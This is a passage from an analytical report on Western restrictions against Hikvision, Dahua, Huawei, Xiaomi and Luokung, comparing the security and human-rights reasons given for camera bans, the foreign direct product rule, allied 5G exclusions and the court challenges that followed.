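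One explanation is that human-rights campaigners created the pressure for restrictions, which ministers then justified on security grounds. Britain fits this explanation best. In July 2021 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called for a ban on both firms' equipment in a report on Xinjiang. The health department reportedly stopped buying Hikvision cameras on ethical grounds in April 2022. Three months later, 67 members of Parliament backed a call for a wider ban by the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch. But when Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for government security, announced the restriction that November, he cited the threat to the country and the cameras' growing capability and connectivity, and did not mention Xinjiang or either company.

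Even in Britain the campaign may not have been decisive. Some of the campaigners had also warned about spying, and Dowden's announcement came two weeks after the FCC stopped authorising new models from the two companies. In Australia, the pressure concerned both the risk of spying and the companies' role in Xinjiang from the start. James Paterson, an opposition senator who raised both issues, questioned department after department and counted more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices on government property. The defence minister, Richard Marles, promised to remove the devices on security grounds.

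The explanation fails for the United States, where Congress passed the procurement ban 14 months before Commerce accused the companies of involvement in human-rights abuses in Xinjiang. It also fits Canada poorly, because the review there began with a missed filing. Hikvision opened its Canadian business in 2015 without notifying the government, as the Investment Canada Act required, and officials contacted it about this in September 2024. Justice Angela Furlanetto recounts this history in the Federal Court's *Hikvision Canada Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025).

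Canadian officials used some of the same facts that human-rights campaigners cite. Their evidence included a report by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, on surveillance contracts that Hikvision had won from China's Ministry of Public Security. In its 2019 listing, the United States had treated selling to Chinese police as complicity in repression, but Canadian officials treated it as a sign of closeness to the Chinese state, and so of a risk of espionage. When the judge noted that Canada was "not alone in its national security concerns", she cited the American procurement ban and the FCC's rules but didn't mention the Entity List.

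The law Canada used against Hikvision left it little choice about which reason to give. Under the Investment Canada Act, the government can order a business to close after a national security review only if it finds a danger to national security. Canada can also freeze assets over human-rights abuses, as it did to Chinese officials over Xinjiang in 2021, but freezing Hikvision's assets would have been much harsher than closing a sales office with 66 employees.

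The scope of the bans also suggests that security was a real motive. The British, Australian and American measures concentrate on government buildings and other sensitive places, which are where a buyer worried about spying would be most concerned. A buyer who objects to Hikvision's work in Xinjiang has as much reason to avoid its cameras in a car park as in a ministry, since the money goes to the same company. According to Biometric Update, Hikvision cameras were still widely used in Scotland's public CCTV networks when Canada acted in 2025, despite calls for a British ban.

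### The American court case

Congress imposed the American ban in stages, and the order of those stages decided the companies' lawsuit. The 2018 procurement law named Hikvision and Dahua. In March 2020 Congress told the FCC to create the Covered List and include any equipment the 2018 law covered, and the FCC listed the two firms' cameras a year later. In June 2021 the FCC proposed to stop authorising listed equipment for sale, but some commenters doubted that it had the power. The Secure Equipment Act settled the matter that November by ordering the FCC to go ahead.

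The companies' American subsidiaries argued that their cameras are not "communications equipment" under the 2020 law and should never have been on the list. In the D.C. Circuit's *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), Judge Florence Pan wrote that Congress knew in November 2021 that the cameras were on the list and ratified its contents by banning everything on it. Any earlier mistake by the FCC therefore no longer mattered, so she didn't decide whether the subsidiaries were right. Pan had told the companies' lawyers at the hearing that the court couldn't write an opinion implying that Congress "was just kidding", according to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit Judges Appear Skeptical of Chinese Video Surveillance Manufacturers* (2023).

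Pan added that courts should resolve any remaining ambiguity with deference to the government on national security. She cited the FedEx ruling, which Judge Katsas had used against Changji Esquel when the stated reason was forced labour. The same court therefore treated the national-security and forced-labour rationales similarly on this point.

The companies did win their challenge to the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure. The law covers cameras used for the "physical security surveillance of critical infrastructure", and the FCC had defined critical infrastructure as anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions, including food and water supply. The companies pointed out that this could include coffee shops, dry cleaners and used-car lots. At the hearing, the FCC's lawyer couldn't name any infrastructure outside the definition. The judges found the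 definition arbitrary, struck it down and told the FCC to write another.

Changji could not have won a similar victory, because Entity List decisions, unlike FCC orders, are not subject to APA review, whatever the stated reason. Even in Hikvision's case, the judges did not examine whether the cameras are dangerous, because Congress had already decided that question.

Despite their partial victory, the companies still could not get new models authorised in June 2026. They must first submit plans for approval, and the FCC would not approve any until it had a new definition of critical infrastructure. The companies had won the argument about coffee shops, but they still could not sell new models to them. The delay also helped the companies. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), a notice of June 26, banned the import and marketing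 of models authorised before the 2022 rules, but suspended the part about critical infrastructure until a definition exists.

Hikvision also persuaded the FCC to limit this newer ban to the purposes named in the 2018 law. Dealers may still sell old models to shops but not to police stations, and owners may keep using cameras they have already bought. Dealers had warned the FCC about their losses. Russell Electric & Security Services reported $28,000 of Hikvision stock but said Hikvision accounted for all its revenue. Another commenter held $500,000 of stock. The FCC acknowledged that some would lose sales but ruled that this did not outweigh the security finding, which no commenter had disputed.

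In December 2025 Hikvision sued again, this time over the October 2025 rules that let the FCC restrict equipment it has already authorised. The FCC replied that Hikvision has no standing to challenge the agency's treatment of modular transmitters, which are small radio units built into other devices (Dreid, 2026, *Hikvision Lacks Standing In FCC Fight, DC Circ. Told*). The judges "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision at the hearing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*, and no ruling is known yet.

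Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has also refused devices that contain certain components made by companies on the Covered List, even if the finished product comes from an unlisted brand. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the first two devices the agency blocked, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter, had chips from a Huawei subsidiary. The rule could also block other brands' cameras built around Hikvision or Dahua parts.

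### Canada's closure order

Canada has taken the harshest measure of any ally against either company, though it does not apply to Dahua. On June 27, 2025, the federal cabinet ordered Hikvision Canada to stop operating at once and wind up within 120 days. The subsidiary had to dismiss its staff and could not sell its stock to anyone doing business in Canada. The government also banned federal departments and state-owned corporations from buying or using Hikvision products.

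Officials had given Hikvision a summary of their concerns during the review. They argued that Chinese law compels companies to help the state's intelligence services, which leaves Hikvision's technology and data open to exploitation "wherever located and collected", and that more sales in Canada would increase the risk of espionage. They also had evidence that a Chinese state body indirectly held 41.12 percent of the votes in Hikvision, and that two of Hikvision's nine directors sat on the Communist Party committee of the controlling shareholder. Hikvision was also a top-tier partner in a software-flaw database run by China's civilian intelligence service.

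Hikvision replied that it can't see customers' video, which is encrypted and not stored on its cloud servers, and that no government has ever asked its Canadian unit for user data. It told teiss (2025) that the decision seemed to rest on "the parent company's country of origin". Much of the government's case does rest on ownership and Chinese law, and the evidence it gave the court included no known instance of a Hikvision camera spying in Canada. Officials did not need to show one, because the legal test concerns future risk.

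Hikvision asked the Federal Court to suspend the order until a judge could review it. The government conceded that Hikvision had raised a serious issue and would suffer some irreparable harm, so the court had to decide which side would be harmed more. Hikvision's best argument was that Canadians could still buy its cameras from third parties, and closing the local office would only remove the security updates and technical support that keep them safe. Furlanetto answered that the order was meant to stop the cameras from spreading further, and refused the suspension in September 2025. She added that she would have refused it even if the harms had been equal, because Hikvision had filed its notification nine years late.

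This did not decide whether the order is lawful. She expected a full hearing to be at least four months away, and the court is not known to have decided the case since. Reuters reported that Hikvision also gave notice of an arbitration claim under a 2014 investment treaty between Canada and China. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault notes that the treaty excludes disputes over certain decisions under the Investment Canada Act, so that claim may not get far.

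Canadian security orders can be reversed, as TikTok's was. In November 2024 the cabinet ordered TikTok to wind up its Canadian business, under the same law and for the same broad reason as in Hikvision's case. TikTok sued, and in January 2026 the court set the order aside with the consent of both sides, according to the law firm Cassels. On March 9 the government let TikTok stay in return for binding commitments, according to the Government of Canada's *National security decisions*. The order against Hikvision "appears to remain in effect", according to Davies' *Investment Canada Act*, a 2026 law-firm guide.

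Both orders concerned national security, so the stated reason can't explain why only one survived. State ownership is a more likely cause. TikTok's parent is a private company, while Canadian officials classed Hikvision as state-owned, which brings closer scrutiny under their guidelines. The risk of political backlash may matter too, because millions of Canadians use TikTok and would notice if it declined, while few know who makes the security cameras in shops.

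### The asset freeze that Washington considered

In early May 2022 the Financial Times reported that the Biden administration was considering putting Hikvision on the SDN List under the Global Magnitsky Act. The listing would have imposed the harshest financial sanction on human-rights grounds. No well-known Chinese technology brand was on the list at the time.

Within days, Jon Bateman urged President Biden to drop the idea of sanctioning Hikvision, in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions* (2022). Hikvision, he wrote, had supplied cameras for detention centres, mosques and schools in Xinjiang, and had marketed software that claimed to tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese. He accepted that it arguably had the worst human-rights record of any globally recognisable Chinese technology company. But he objected to sanctions because they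 could cut Hikvision off from reputable banks and from customers in every country that feared American penalties.

Bateman argued that Beijing could not be seen to let Washington cripple a national champion, so it might freeze an American company's assets or move closer to Russia, and Congress would then demand further punishment. A listing would also set a precedent in the United States, because officials would have to explain why they had spared Dahua, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and DJI, which had all faced accusations over Xinjiang. Foreign companies and governments might conclude that a full technological break was coming and start cutting ties early. He thought a listing would achieve little, because Beijing had kept to its policies in Xinjiang despite worldwide outrage. He preferred tighter export controls on products such as business software and "smart" heavy equipment, which are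 harder to divert because they need continuing support from the seller.

The National Interest's *Is the U.S. Ready to Escalate Technological Competition with China?* set out the case for putting Hikvision on the SDN List. The administration had used its Magnitsky powers widely in its first year and had made promoting democracy part of its security strategy. According to this argument, listing Hikvision would hold a company to account for building the tools of repression. Washington had also set a loose precedent in 2020, when it listed CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned technology company, for helping Venezuela's government control the internet.

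Another argument for the listing is that no other measure affected most of Hikvision's foreign sales. American and allied bans cover certain buildings or a single market, and the company sold in more than 180 countries. If the aim was to make aiding repression expensive, only an asset freeze would have done it. Bateman's point about Xinjiang doesn't fully answer this argument, because a listing can punish a company and deter others without changing Chinese policy. He is more convincing on retaliation. China's own blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, was still empty in 2022, but in February 2023 Beijing added Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary over arms sales to Taiwan.

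The Treasury did not go ahead and is not known to have explained why. One plausible reason is the burden on Americans, since more than 100 American municipalities had bought Hikvision equipment and would have needed a Treasury licence even to patch their cameras' software. Another is fear of retaliation. A third is the administration's preference for lighter tools against companies, shown five months earlier when it chose only a securities ban for SenseTime. These explanations concern the size of the company and the severity of the tool, and none suggests that officials doubted the human-rights case. A weaker tool citing the same abuses might have been easier to approve.

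### Sales, exits and investors

Hikvision kept growing under the restrictions. Its annual reports show that revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, and sales outside China, excluding some newer businesses, from about 16 billion to about 26 billion. Net profit was about 12 billion yuan in both years. Weak spending by Chinese local governments probably explains much of the lack of profit growth, but the cost of replacing American chips may have contributed. Dahua is smaller and more exposed to foreign restrictions because it earns about half its revenue abroad, but its sales also rose, from about 26 billion yuan in 2019 to about 32 billion in 2024.

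These totals don't show losses in particular markets. Dahua left the United States in early 2024 by selling its business there to a subsidiary of Foxlink, a Taiwanese electronics group, which renamed it Luminys. Hikvision has lost the right to run a business in Canada and can't introduce new models in the United States. Both companies have made up for these losses in countries without comparable restrictions. They have retreated where a government closed the market or froze authorisations, but stayed where it only banned cameras from official buildings.

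A public warning of espionage, without an enforced ban, was evidently not enough to stop Canadian distributors from buying from Hikvision. A week after ordering Hikvision Canada to close, the government agreed to let it operate until a judge had decided whether to suspend the order. The Record's *Canada suspends Hikvision operations over national security concerns* reported that the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, had by then publicly encouraged Canadians to "take note of this decision and make their own decisions accordingly". According to the Federal Court, distributors reinstated cancelled orders and placed new ones. They may have been stocking up before a shutdown, or meeting commitments to their own customers. Most end users in Canada, according to Hikvision's filing, run small and medium-sized businesses of no strategic importance, and spying may not worry them much.

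Investors reacted far more strongly to the threatened asset freeze. Hikvision's shares lost more than 20 percent of their value, or about $15 billion, after the Financial Times report, according to The National Interest. Investors can hardly have been surprised by the accusation about Xinjiang, which was more than two years old by then, but the news that Washington might use its harshest tool was new. Chinese shares were volatile that spring, with Shanghai under lockdown, so the report may not account for the whole fall.

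The effect of ethical objections alone is harder to find. Denmark's AkademikerPension is among the funds reported to have dropped Hikvision over human rights. Much larger sales resulted from the military investment ban of November 2020, which covered Hikvision. The index providers FTSE Russell and MSCI removed the company from their main indexes within about two months, and funds that copy those indexes then had to sell, regardless of their managers' views on Xinjiang. This makes it nearly impossible to tell whether an investor who left Hikvision in that period did so for moral reasons or because of the ban.

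## Huawei: a national-security listing and allied network bans

Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment, which is much harder to replace than security cameras. By 2019, many mobile operators in allied countries had built their 4G networks with Huawei equipment and planned to use it for 5G. The United States lobbied allies harder against Huawei than against any other Chinese company, mostly on security grounds, so this case should show whether security arguments persuade allies. But in 2020 the United States also cut off much of Huawei's chip supply, which gave allies another reason to drop the company, whether or not they believed it was a threat.

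### The charges behind the listing

The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on May 16, 2019. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), uses the standard phrase "national security or foreign policy interests", which is vaguer than the usual description of this as a national-security listing. Its main example of Huawei's conduct concerns Iran. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged Huawei on 13 counts, alleging that it knowingly caused American goods, technology and banking services to reach Iran without a licence and conspired with an Iranian affiliate to deceive the office that enforces sanctions. Huawei has pleaded not guilty, and in July 2025 a judge refused to dismiss most of the charges.

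The notice bases the listing on a sanctions case over Iran and doesn't mention spying, sabotage or 5G. A government choosing network suppliers has little reason to care about that case. From the start, American diplomats made a different argument to allies, that Chinese law could force Huawei to help the state's intelligence services and that a company maintaining a phone network is well placed to listen in or shut it down.

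The listing itself did limited damage at first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later gave two explanations. Huawei concluded that many of its components and products fell below the usual 25 percent threshold for American content. It also said it had expected the listing and stockpiled parts. The stockpile gave it time to replace American chips with ones designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon.

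### How the foreign direct product rule works

HiSilicon designs chips but relied on foundries, factories that make chips for other companies, to manufacture them, above all TSMC in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS targeted this dependence by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and applies US export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. Earlier versions mostly covered sensitive goods, such as military items and satellites, going to particular countries. The new version, published in the Federal Register as *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), applied based on who the customer was.

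The May 2020 rule can require a Taiwanese foundry to get an American licence before delivering a HiSilicon-designed phone processor to Huawei, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The foundry needs the licence if Huawei or a listed affiliate developed the design and any equipment essential to making the chip, including testing machines, is a direct product of certain American technology or software. Nearly every advanced foundry has such equipment. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. Foundries had until September 14 to ship chips already in production on May 15.

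That left Huawei free to buy chips that other companies had designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap on August 17 with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The rule now covered chips from such a plant "no matter from whose design", if Huawei was a party to the sale or the chips would go into its products. BIS refused to exempt older chip technology, but it agreed to consider licences case by case for items that could support only 4G and earlier networks. It also listed 38 more affiliates, mostly cloud-computing units and laboratories.

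The rule also covers products other than chips. In September 2020, the American hard-drive maker Seagate announced that it would keep supplying Huawei, although its only two competitors had stopped. Over about a year, it shipped more than 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth about $1.1 billion, to Huawei or in deals involving Huawei. The drives were ordinary commercial goods, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determined that Seagate's overseas factories used equipment derived from controlled American technology. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, more than twice BIS's estimate of its profit on the sales, according to *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

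Critics in international law object that the rule governs trade in ordinary goods between foreigners. A state can normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do. Under the "protective principle", it can also act against foreigners abroad who threaten its security, and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make a similar exception for essential security interests. Tribunals give governments wide discretion to define those interests, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that a government must invoke them in good faith.

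The critics find the rule easier to justify for Huawei alone than for the hundreds of companies that similar rules now cover. They also point out that Washington suspended its affiliates rule as part of a deal with China over rare earths, which makes the security justification look like a trade tactic.

The stated reason could matter legally here. The protective principle suits a security listing better than a human-rights one. To defend a human-rights listing, Washington might have to argue that the abuses are offences of universal concern, which any state may act against. But no tribunal is likely to settle the question. The United States does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and its veto on new appointments has paralysed the WTO's appeals body, so the losing side can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing.

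### Why Britain changed its mind

In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G, excluding "high risk" suppliers from the sensitive core of the network and capping them at 35 percent of the access network, which connects phones to masts. Officials had already heard the American security argument many times. Segal recounts in *The United Kingdom Bans Huawei From 5G Networks* that Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, had at one point warned that a deal with Huawei would endanger intelligence sharing.

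The NCSC agreed that Huawei was a high-risk supplier, but thought it could manage the risk. Huawei and the government had maintained special arrangements since 2010 for checking the company's products, centred on a facility in Banbury that Huawei owned and the NCSC directed. The NCSC had also considered the 2019 listing and judged the risk from Huawei's replacement parts manageable.

On July 14 ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove all of it from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* says that they acted "in response to new US sanctions". The NCSC had considered four ways in which Huawei might continue to supply Britain:

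- It could break US export law, which Huawei said it would not do and Britain would not accept.
- It could use other companies' standard processors. The NCSC doubted that Huawei could redesign its products around them safely, given its record in software engineering, and expected Washington to close this route too, as it did a month later.
- It could build equipment largely without American technology, "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades.
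- Washington could relax the rule, which seemed unlikely.

The rule also appeared to stop Huawei from sending affected products and designs to Banbury, because the facility was part of a listed company. The inspections that had made Huawei acceptable in January could no longer work properly. Britain's stated reason was still security, but much of the new risk came from the American rule, not from anything Huawei had done since January. Apart from some fibre equipment, the UK government's *Draft Designated Vendor Direction* barred operators from using Huawei products whose manufacture or supply chain had changed because of the American amendments of May and August 2020.

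The rule doesn't fully explain the decision, though. Segal also points to worsening relations with China over Covid-19 and Hong Kong, and cites a poll in which 83 percent of respondents said they distrusted China. Some Conservative members of Parliament had already rebelled over Huawei in March, two months before the rule. The NCSC also wrote that the rule did not affect support for existing equipment, although it feared that a later sanction might. A ban on new purchases follows fairly directly from the NCSC's analysis, but an order to remove installed equipment goes further and probably had more to do with politics.

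The security argument alone had therefore failed to produce a full ban, and the rule most likely determined when the ban came. The human-rights argument seems to have played little part. The British announcement did not mention human rights, and the State Department announced visa restrictions on some Huawei employees over human-rights abuses a day later, on July 15.

### Allies that acted before and after the rule

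Other governments show that the security argument could be enough.

| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Australia | Excluded 5G suppliers likely to be subject to a foreign government's directions |
| November 2018 | New Zealand | Rejected an operator's plan to use Huawei for 5G |
| July 2020 | Britain | Ban on new 5G equipment; removal by the end of 2027 |
| July 2020 | France | Time-limited permits for Huawei 5G equipment, in effect a phase-out |
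| October 2020 | Sweden | Excluded Huawei from newly licensed 5G networks |
| May 2022 | Canada | Announced a ban covering new and existing 5G equipment |
| July 2024 | Germany | Removal from 5G core networks by the end of 2026, with further limits by 2029 |

Australia and New Zealand acted before Commerce listed Huawei, so neither the listing nor the chip rule can have caused their decisions. Both countries were close intelligence partners of Washington, and Australia had already kept Huawei out of its national broadband network in 2012. Sweden and Canada acted after the rule but also stressed the risk that Beijing could direct a Chinese supplier. The rule may have made their decisions easier, since it cast doubt everywhere on Huawei as a long-term supplier.

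A CSIS survey from about 2020 suggests that many influential people in allied countries accepted the security case. In Asia and Europe, 67 percent of the "thought leaders" surveyed supported banning Huawei from their own 5G markets, including 85 percent in Japan and 76 percent in South Korea. Only 30 percent of those who wanted a ban also wanted to stop trade in telecoms components with the company. Despite this support, South Korea never imposed a general ban, and LG Uplus, one of its three mobile operators, kept using Huawei equipment.

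Governments followed the same pattern of restricting what they bought from Huawei but not what their companies sold to it, partly because of their laws. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the EU and its members have no equivalent of the Entity List and would have to use sanctions powers to target a particular company. Japan has a list of restricted buyers, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. No ally had publicly put such controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips because of American law; Taiwan had no matching ban.

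### The EU's voluntary measures and the fight over binding ones

The EU agreed its 5G toolbox on January 29, 2020, a day after Britain's first decision. The toolbox recommended, but did not require, that member states assess suppliers and restrict high-risk ones, excluding them from key parts of the network where necessary. By June 2023, according to the European Commission, 24 of the 27 members had adopted or were preparing laws allowing such restrictions, but only ten had used them to restrict or exclude a supplier. The Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. Most governments either disagreed or decided that acting on the warning would cost too much.

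By one industry estimate, Chinese companies had supplied more than half of Germany's 5G radio equipment. The interior ministry's 2024 agreement with network operators therefore gave them until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese components from the core, and until the end of 2029 to replace critical management systems in the rest of the network. They can leave most of the antennas in place. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to keep Huawei out of 6G. Operators have not yet built 6G networks, so excluding Huawei from them would cost far less than removing it from 5G.

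In January 2026 the Commission proposed making the restrictions binding by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under the original draft, the Commission could designate a country as a source of cyber risk and treat suppliers with ties to it as high-risk. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months from the supplier list's publication to remove those companies' components from key network assets, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

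Operators opposed the plan mainly because of its cost. In September, 17 telecoms executives, including the heads of Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica, warned that replacing equipment could cost up to €40 billion, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026). Their companies would pay that cost, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicizing the figure. Magenta Telekom, an Austrian operator, objected instead to excluding manufacturers "solely on the basis of their origin" and wanted security requirements and certification, according to People's Daily Online's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), which is also from state media. EU governments then proposed a more flexible deadline that would take account of the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states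 call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

Politico reported that EU governments dropped the power to designate countries in late November because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment, and the EU is still trying to remove Huawei from critical systems (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change, while Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken Europe's influence.

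The retreat shows that the wording of a security measure can matter politically. Both versions allowed the EU to exclude Huawei, but only the first would have officially labeled China a threat, which governments thought would bring more retaliation. The final law may also be weaker, because restricting a whole country's suppliers one company at a time will be harder.

### Governments that declined

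Some governments rejected the security argument or doubted that it justified the cost. Hungary's government welcomed Huawei into its 5G rollout in 2019, and its foreign minister saw no evidence of a threat. Hungary also hosted a large Huawei supply centre and was courting Chinese investment. Spain limited some uses of Chinese equipment but gave Huawei a contract to store police wiretap recordings, a decision it defended in 2025 after American lawmakers objected. Brazil allowed its operators to use Huawei but required a separate secure network for the federal government.

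Segal had expected Britain's reasoning to be less persuasive elsewhere, especially in developing countries, where cheap and reliable equipment matters more. Britain could afford to replace Huawei's equipment over seven years. A poorer country without a good network would give up coverage to avoid a risk its officials might consider remote, or no worse than the risk of American spying.

### Huawei in court

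Huawei sued in Texas in March 2019 to challenge the 2018 procurement law that also named Hikvision and Dahua. It argued that the law was a bill of attainder, an act by which a legislature punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. Judge Amos Mazzant dismissed the case in February 2020, finding that Congress was deciding how to spend federal money, not punishing Huawei. Huawei is not known to have sued over its Entity listing, which courts would review only under the narrow standard under which Changji Esquel lost.

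Huawei also lost a challenge to an FCC rule that barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on its equipment. In 2021 the court applied ordinary APA standards and accepted the FCC's reading of its powers as reasonable. *Loper Bright* would help Huawei little now, because Congress has since written its own restrictions.

European courts have also mostly accepted governments' security judgements. A Stockholm court upheld Sweden's exclusion of Huawei in June 2021, relying heavily on assessments by the security police and the armed forces, and an appeals court agreed a year later. Huawei responded with an arbitration claim under an investment treaty. In France, two operators, SFR and Bouygues Telecom, objected to a law that could force them to replace Huawei equipment at their own expense, but the Constitutional Council upheld it in February 2021. The EU's Court of Justice has since been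 asked, in an Estonian operator's case, whether EU law permits such exclusions.

As with Hikvision in Canada, the governments only had to show a risk, whereas a human-rights case would usually depend on what the company had already done.

### What happened to Huawei's business

Huawei's annual reports show a steep fall after the chip rule and a slow recovery.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Of which consumer devices | Net profit |
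|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 | 467 | 63 |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 | 65 |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 | 114 |
| 2022 | 642 | 215 | 36 |
| 2023 | 704 | 252 | 87 |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 | 63 |

Huawei's 2021 profit is misleading because it includes gains from selling businesses, among them Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Selling Honor also removed its revenue from the total, so the fall in 2021 revenue exaggerates how much the remaining business shrank. But Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough chips for it, so the sale was largely a result of the rule.

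Huawei's sales to telecoms operators fell about 6 percent, from about 303 billion yuan in 2020 to 284 billion in 2022, while its sales of consumer devices fell by more than half. Allied network bans could affect only the operator business, whereas the chip rule affected both. This suggests the chip rule did much more damage than the bans, at least in the first two years. Spending on 5G in China made up for some of the business Huawei lost abroad. Its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 206 billion yuan in 2019 to about 148 billion in 2024, although phones account for part of that fall.

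The 2019 listing had already hurt Huawei's phone sales abroad by cutting off new models from Google's apps. Chinese buyers don't use those apps, and in the second quarter of 2020 Huawei briefly sold more phones than any other company in the world. It then ran out of chips, and its recovery began in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, whose processor came from SMIC, a Chinese foundry. By the second quarter of 2025, Huawei again led the Chinese market, with about 18 percent of sales, but it has not regained its former position abroad.

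### Did the restrictions speed up substitution?

Huawei's AI chips are the main evidence for the claim that American restrictions pushed China to replace foreign technology sooner. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI processors in 2018, and TSMC made the early ones. In 2022, Washington barred Nvidia, the leading American supplier, from selling its best AI chips to China. Chinese developers such as iFlytek then needed an alternative, and Huawei became the most important domestic one. Huawei also increased its research spending from about 132 billion yuan in 2019 to 180 billion in 2024.

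The restrictions clearly changed Huawei's suppliers and customers, but it is less clear that they sped up the development of better Chinese chips. Huawei's 2020 flagship phone had a processor made with TSMC's 5-nanometre process, then the most advanced available. Three years after the rule, the 2023 model had a processor made by SMIC with a 7-nanometre process, which is one generation older.

Huawei also continued to depend on foreign manufacturing even as it recovered. SMIC uses many foreign machines, and in 2024 analysts found that an Ascend processor contained a TSMC-made chip, which Huawei had apparently obtained through another company. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese developers wanted. Huawei was still not independent of American tools by then, though the NCSC's warning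 that this would take decades may prove too pessimistic.

Chinese companies would have replaced some foreign chips with domestic ones even without the listing. Huawei founded HiSilicon in 2004, and Beijing made domestic chips a priority years before the listing. The strongest argument that the listing had an additional effect is that it increased demand for domestic chips. Before 2019, Huawei and other Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips when they could buy the best from abroad, so Chinese foundries had few demanding customers to learn from. The restrictions gave SMIC such customers. Whether this helps China in the long run depends on how quickly SMIC improves without the most advanced foreign machines, which separate export controls prevent it from buying.

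These effects do not depend on why Washington listed Huawei. In October 2022 Commerce applied a similar foreign direct product rule to SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, which it had originally listed over human rights in Xinjiang. Foundries abroad then had to treat these companies much as they treated Huawei.

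## Xiaomi, Luokung, Hesai and DJI: military-company designations in court

Huawei is not known to have challenged its place on the Entity List in court, and the textile mill Changji Esquel lost when it challenged its own. Companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies have a better chance, because judges review those decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act and can compare the Pentagon's reasons with its evidence. The stated reason for these listings is always national security, so the lawsuits show how well that rationale holds up under judicial review. The drone maker DJI also faces restrictions over surveillance in Xinjiang, so its case allows a comparison of the human-rights and national-security rationales.

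### An old list and a new investment ban

In 1998 Congress told the Pentagon, in a provision known as Section 1237, to list "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The provision at first covered mainly companies that the People's Liberation Army owned or controlled. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts that in 2004 Congress decided the definition missed companies helping to modernise China's forces. Congress added companies "affiliated with" the army or a Chinese ministry, and companies that the defence industry owned or controlled.

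The Pentagon had 90 days to produce the first list but did not do so until June 2020. *Alternate Realities* (Hawes and Li, 2023) traces the sudden activity to a bipartisan 2019 letter from four members of Congress, who warned that Beijing was enlisting civilian companies for military purposes.

Executive Order 13959, which President Trump signed on November 12, 2020, barred US persons from buying the publicly traded securities of any company on the Pentagon's list. It declared a national emergency on the ground that Chinese companies raised money from Americans while Beijing compelled them to support its military and intelligence services. Trump amended the order in January 2021 to also require investors to sell their existing holdings within 365 days of a company's listing. These restrictions applied without a separate Treasury decision on each company, which is now required.

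By January 14, 2021, the list had 44 companies, and Hawes and Li found signs of haste in it. The Pentagon misspelled Luokung's name and did not correct it for two months. It listed "Huawei", which is not the full name of any of Huawei's dozens of companies. It also named the parent companies of China's three big telecoms operators but not the subsidiaries whose shares Americans traded. The New York Stock Exchange announced it would delist the subsidiaries, then reversed the decision.

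### The evidence against Xiaomi and Luokung

Xiaomi, which mainly makes smartphones, and Luokung, a mapping and location-data company, both sued in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked Xiaomi's designation in March 2021 and Luokung's in May.

The Pentagon cited two facts from Xiaomi's 2019 annual report. The company was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon called essential to modern military operations, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received an award from China's industry ministry as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". Contreras answered that any consumer electronics company has to keep up with 5G and AI. He wrote that the Pentagon's logic would let it list any Chinese company whose technology has a military use, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. Entrepreneurs in many civilian industries had won the same award.

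The evidence against Luokung came from its website and press articles. The company designed technology with "potential" military uses and had agreements with government bodies, state-owned companies and Huawei on matters such as city planning and agriculture. Contreras found that this evidence showed at most that Luokung might sell to customers with ties to the Chinese state, as Apple does.

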